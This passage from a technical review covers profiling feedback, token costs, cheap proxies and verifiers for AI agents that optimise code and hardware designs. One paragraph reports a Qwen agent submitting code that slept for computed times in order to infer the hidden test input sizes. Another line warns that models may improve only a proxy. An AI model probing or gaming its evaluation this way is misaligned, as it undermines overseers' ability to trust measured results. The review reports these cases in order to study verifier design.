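where $n$ is the number of kernels and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the speedup between identical runs. With 40 kernels, this is about 1.3× for gpt-oss and 2.0× for Qwen. By the same formula, detecting a 1.1× gain would take roughly 290 kernels with gpt-oss and 2,050 with Qwen. Only five of the 48 comparisons gave positive evidence that speed stayed the same to within a factor of 1.2. The rest of the non-significant results are inconclusive, so they are weak evidence that the additions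 did nothing.

### When a lower token bill is a real saving

The profiling tools did reduce token use, by 1.21× on average, but much of that came from Kimi, which used 2.29× fewer tokens. The other six comparisons average only about 1.09×. Kimi's code was also slower with the tools, at 0.72× (again not significant after correction). In two more rows of the table above, Kimi also used half as many tokens or fewer and wrote slower code. It may have used fewer tokens simply because it stopped earlier. A fair test would compare the code's speed at equal token use.

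Comparisons of token use also depend on how tokens are counted. With Qwen, Claude Code used 2.34 times as many tokens as OpenHands if every resent token counts in full, but about the same number if each token in the context counts once. A verifier's designer should therefore record new input, cached input and output tokens separately.

The evidence for basic timing feedback is clearer. Budanaz and colleagues removed only the tool that tells an agent its current speedup. The agents' code then ran at 0.81× its previous speed on scientific kernels and 0.86× on small loops, while token use fell by 1.78× and 1.42×. So the tool made the code about 1.2 times as fast for 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens. If a program uses $1,000 of computing time a month, a 1.2× speedup saves about $167 a month and pays for $5 of extra tokens within a day. The feedback probably isn't worth it for a script that someone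 runs once.

An agent can extract more information than the designer intended from even a single number, and richer feedback gives it more ways to do so. One Qwen agent tried to work out the sizes of the hidden inputs from the reported speedup by submitting code that slept for a time calculated from those sizes. This gained it nothing, because the final grade used different inputs.

### Feedback in an unfamiliar language

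Feedback also has little value if the model can't act on it. This may have happened when Redko and colleagues had models write kernels in TVM's internal language. In their loop, one model call writes a kernel. Another reads the result and prescribes a repair if the kernel failed, or a further optimisation if it worked. The table shows the share of correct kernels in the first and fifth rounds on KernelBench's Level 2 tasks, with smaller inputs than the benchmark normally uses.

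| Model | CUDA | TVM's language |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33% → 44% | 65% → 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% → 17% | 69% → 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35% → 56% | 77% → 49% |

The two columns report results from different tasks. For CUDA, the model had to translate PyTorch code, whereas for TVM it started with a correct but unoptimised program. Redko and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't attribute the difference to familiarity alone.

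The fall in TVM doesn't mean the feedback was worthless either, because the loop kept asking for optimisations after a kernel worked, and the table reports the fifth version even if an earlier one was better. A search that keeps its best version would waste only the failed rounds. More kernels improved on the first attempt with the feedback loop than with an agent that wrote five kernels independently and then a sixth after seeing all five results. The two methods were close only for CUDA at the benchmark's normal sizes.

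In CUDA, better correctness hardly improved speed. After five rounds on the tasks in the table, at most 2% of CUDA kernels were both correct and faster than PyTorch's compiler, compared with 23% to 40% of TVM kernels.

Models may also fail to use facts about the workload. Redko and colleagues asked two models to write three kinds of CUDA kernel for ten input sizes. Every prompt included the sizes, and half also included an instruction to pay attention to them. That instruction had no measurable effect on how many kernels worked. The models also kept using the same settings, such as how many numbers to process in one block, whatever the input size. For matrix multiplication, three choices accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. These generic settings could make a kernel up to 1.76× slower than it would be with the best settings for its input size.

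TVM's own tuner, an ordinary search program, found better settings than the models did for about 70% of kernels with unusual sizes, but it was only roughly level with them at KernelBench's normal sizes. The unusual sizes were much smaller. In one task, the matrices shrank from 2,048 × 8,192 and 8,192 × 4,096 to 128 × 512 and 512 × 256. A verifier can therefore save tokens by letting the model design the algorithm and a tuner choose the numerical settings.

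### More feedback or more attempts

An older study, *Compiler Generated Feedback for Large Language Models* (2024), found that generating more answers helped more than feedback. Grubisic, Cummins and colleagues had a model choose compiler settings to make programs smaller and predict the result. The compiler checked the prediction, and the model used the report to try again. Feedback improved the size reduction by about half a percentage point, but generating ten or more answers and keeping the best one gave a much larger gain. Keeping the best of many answers suits program size because the compiler can measure size exactly and with little computation.

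More attempts help if the model already finds the right change occasionally. If it succeeds in 20% of independent attempts, five attempts give it a 67% chance of at least one success. But if it succeeds in only 1% because it never looks at the compiled code where the bottleneck is, five attempts give it a 5% chance, and a profile that points to the right function should be far more useful. PerfAgent's results fit this explanation, since five ordinary attempts nearly matched it on SWE-fficiency-Lite but fell well short on GSO. Although PerfAgent is more elaborate, it also cost less per success on GSO. Dividing the average cost by the expert-matching rate gives about $7 per matched task, compared with $11 for a single OpenHands run.

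### Why profiles help in some studies and not in others

Profiles clearly helped PerfAgent, and selected or interpreted counters helped in the tests of AutoProfiler and KernelPro. HPCAgent-Bench's profiling tools brought no clear gain in speed. Several differences between these studies could explain the mixed results, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Strength of the test |
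|---|---|---|
| Interpreted measurements help more than raw ones | KernelPro did much better with advice added to the same raw counters | Direct, but the advice also contained general GPU knowledge |
| Automatic measurement works better than optional tools | KernelPro's speedups fell when the model chose which checks to run | Direct, but in only one system |
| Profiles help most when the bottleneck is hidden | PerfAgent's profile helped most where experts had changed compiled code | Indirect, because those tasks differ in other ways |
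| Stronger models make better use of profiles | GPT-5.1 gained more from PerfAgent than Kimi-K2 did | Weak, with only two models |
| Profiles help more in large programs | They helped in repositories but not clearly on HPCAgent-Bench's kernels | Conjecture, because no study changed only the size |

HPCAgent-Bench gave its agents the source code of one kernel, so they had much less code to search for the bottleneck. It also let them decide when to use the profiler and how to interpret its output. Either choice could have reduced the profiler's benefit. Presenting a kernel as a Git repository didn't test the effect of program size, because the repository contained only one source file to optimise.

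A better experiment would take slow functions from real repositories and give the same model either the function alone or the whole repository. Half of the runs in each group would include an automatic, interpreted profile. If the profile helped only with whole repositories, its main use would be finding the bottleneck. If it helped equally in both groups, the model would also be using it to work out how to fix the code.

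### Cheap screening

A verifier can also save money by measuring most candidates less thoroughly. It can use a proxy, a cheap measurement that stands in for an expensive one, to decide which candidates get the full test. *KernelBrain* (2026) screens GPU kernels this way. For one attention task, the fastest model-written kernel was 30.9 times as fast as the slowest, so even a rough timing could eliminate the worst. For softmax the ratio was only about 1.3, so rough timings would rank many of those kernels wrongly.

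The same idea works for whole searches. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, found that early progress predicts the final result. They started several kinds of search, stopped the weak ones and gave the remaining budget to the others. With the same total budget, this did better than picking one kind at random or running them all to the end.

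Agents can even develop the proxy themselves. DuoDiscover (2026), a system for problems where evaluation is slow, searches for a cheap measure alongside the solution. Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, adapted it to design prefetchers, the parts of a processor that load data into the cache before a program asks for it. Their system, DuoArchitect, tests designs in three stages:

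| Test | Time per design | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies that the agents write | 1 second to 34 minutes | About 19,800 |
| Shortened simulation | 2 to 3.6 hours | 1,521 |
| Full simulation | 25 to 28.5 hours | 22 |

The final design made the simulated processor 9.2% faster than the baseline, compared with 3.5% for the winner of a human design competition.

### Checking a proxy

A proxy for choosing between candidates has to rank them correctly. Kon and colleagues reran the agents' proxies on designs that had reached the shortened simulation, then counted how often a proxy and the simulation ranked a pair of designs the same way. They ignored pairs that differed by less than 0.1%. Random guessing would agree with the simulation on about half the pairs.

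| Program recordings in the proxy | How much faster than the shortened simulation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3× | 86% (19 of 22) |
| 16–20 | 26× | 77% (55 of 71) |
| 7–15 | 65× | 57% (142 of 250) |
| 6 or fewer | 59× | 50% (67 of 135) |

The smallest proxies were useless for ranking. The difference between the top two rows is uncertain, because 19 correct pairs out of 22 is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 97%.

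Kon and colleagues also tested ways of shortening the simulation itself, using eight published designs. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Eight designs form 28 pairs, and simulating a shorter part of every program put 26 of them in the right order ($\tau = 0.857$). Leaving out programs put 21 in the right order ($\tau = 0.50$) and changed which design came first. For a code verifier, this suggests keeping a variety of inputs and making each one smaller. However, very short simulations of four cores ranked designs poorly, because competition for a shared cache takes time to develop.

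The shortened simulation showed an improvement in 60 of the 69 cases where a proxy predicted one. A noisy proxy can still discard good designs before they reach the later tests, although Kon and colleagues argue that it can't harm the search because those tests determine which design wins. Fully testing a few randomly chosen rejects would show how often the proxy discards good designs.

To check a proxy against real run time, a verifier could measure 30 candidates both ways, which gives 435 pairs to compare. It would then count how often the two measures agree on which candidate is faster, using only pairs whose full timings differ by more than noise. The full timings should come from actual hardware, unlike DuoArchitect's "full" test, which is itself a simulation. The check also needs to be repeated during the search, because a model may find changes that improve only the proxy, much as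 faster isolated kernels often fail to speed up training. Repeating it matters even more in systems such as the one in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026), where a language model writes new proxy objectives to guide the search.

A second machine can serve as a proxy too. Budanaz and colleagues took the final answers for their loop kernels, written for AMD's MI300A chip, and ran them again on NVIDIA's GH200:

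| Language | Skipped as specific to the first machine | Correct among the rest | Rank correlation of speedups | Change in average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 29% | 99% | 0.96 | 1.61× |
| Fortran | 0% | 93% | 0.92 | 1.40× |
| HIP | 25% | 95% | 0.84 | 1.16× |
| Triton | 4% | 98% | 0.95 | 1.09× |

Kernels that gained a lot on one machine usually gained a lot on the other. But these high correlations are across different kernels, and a verifier usually has to choose between versions of the same one. The fastest version on one machine may not be the fastest on the other, so the top candidates still need to be timed on the machine that will run them.

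### Removing a suspected bottleneck

Some of the DuoArchitect tests that used the fewest resources estimated how much speed a fix would gain before an agent wrote it. One agent suspected that the processor was wasting time looking up where data sits in memory. It changed its copy of the simulator so that those lookups took no time, and programs from Google's servers ran 7% to 19% faster. It then tried keeping the lookup tables in different caches. This gained 2.2% to 8.3% in the second-level cache and almost nothing in the larger shared cache, so the agent knew where to put the fix.

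A code verifier can similarly replace a suspect function with a stored answer and time the rest of the program. If a ten-second program still takes 9.8 seconds, speeding up that function alone can save at most about 0.2 seconds, and the model should work on another part of the program.
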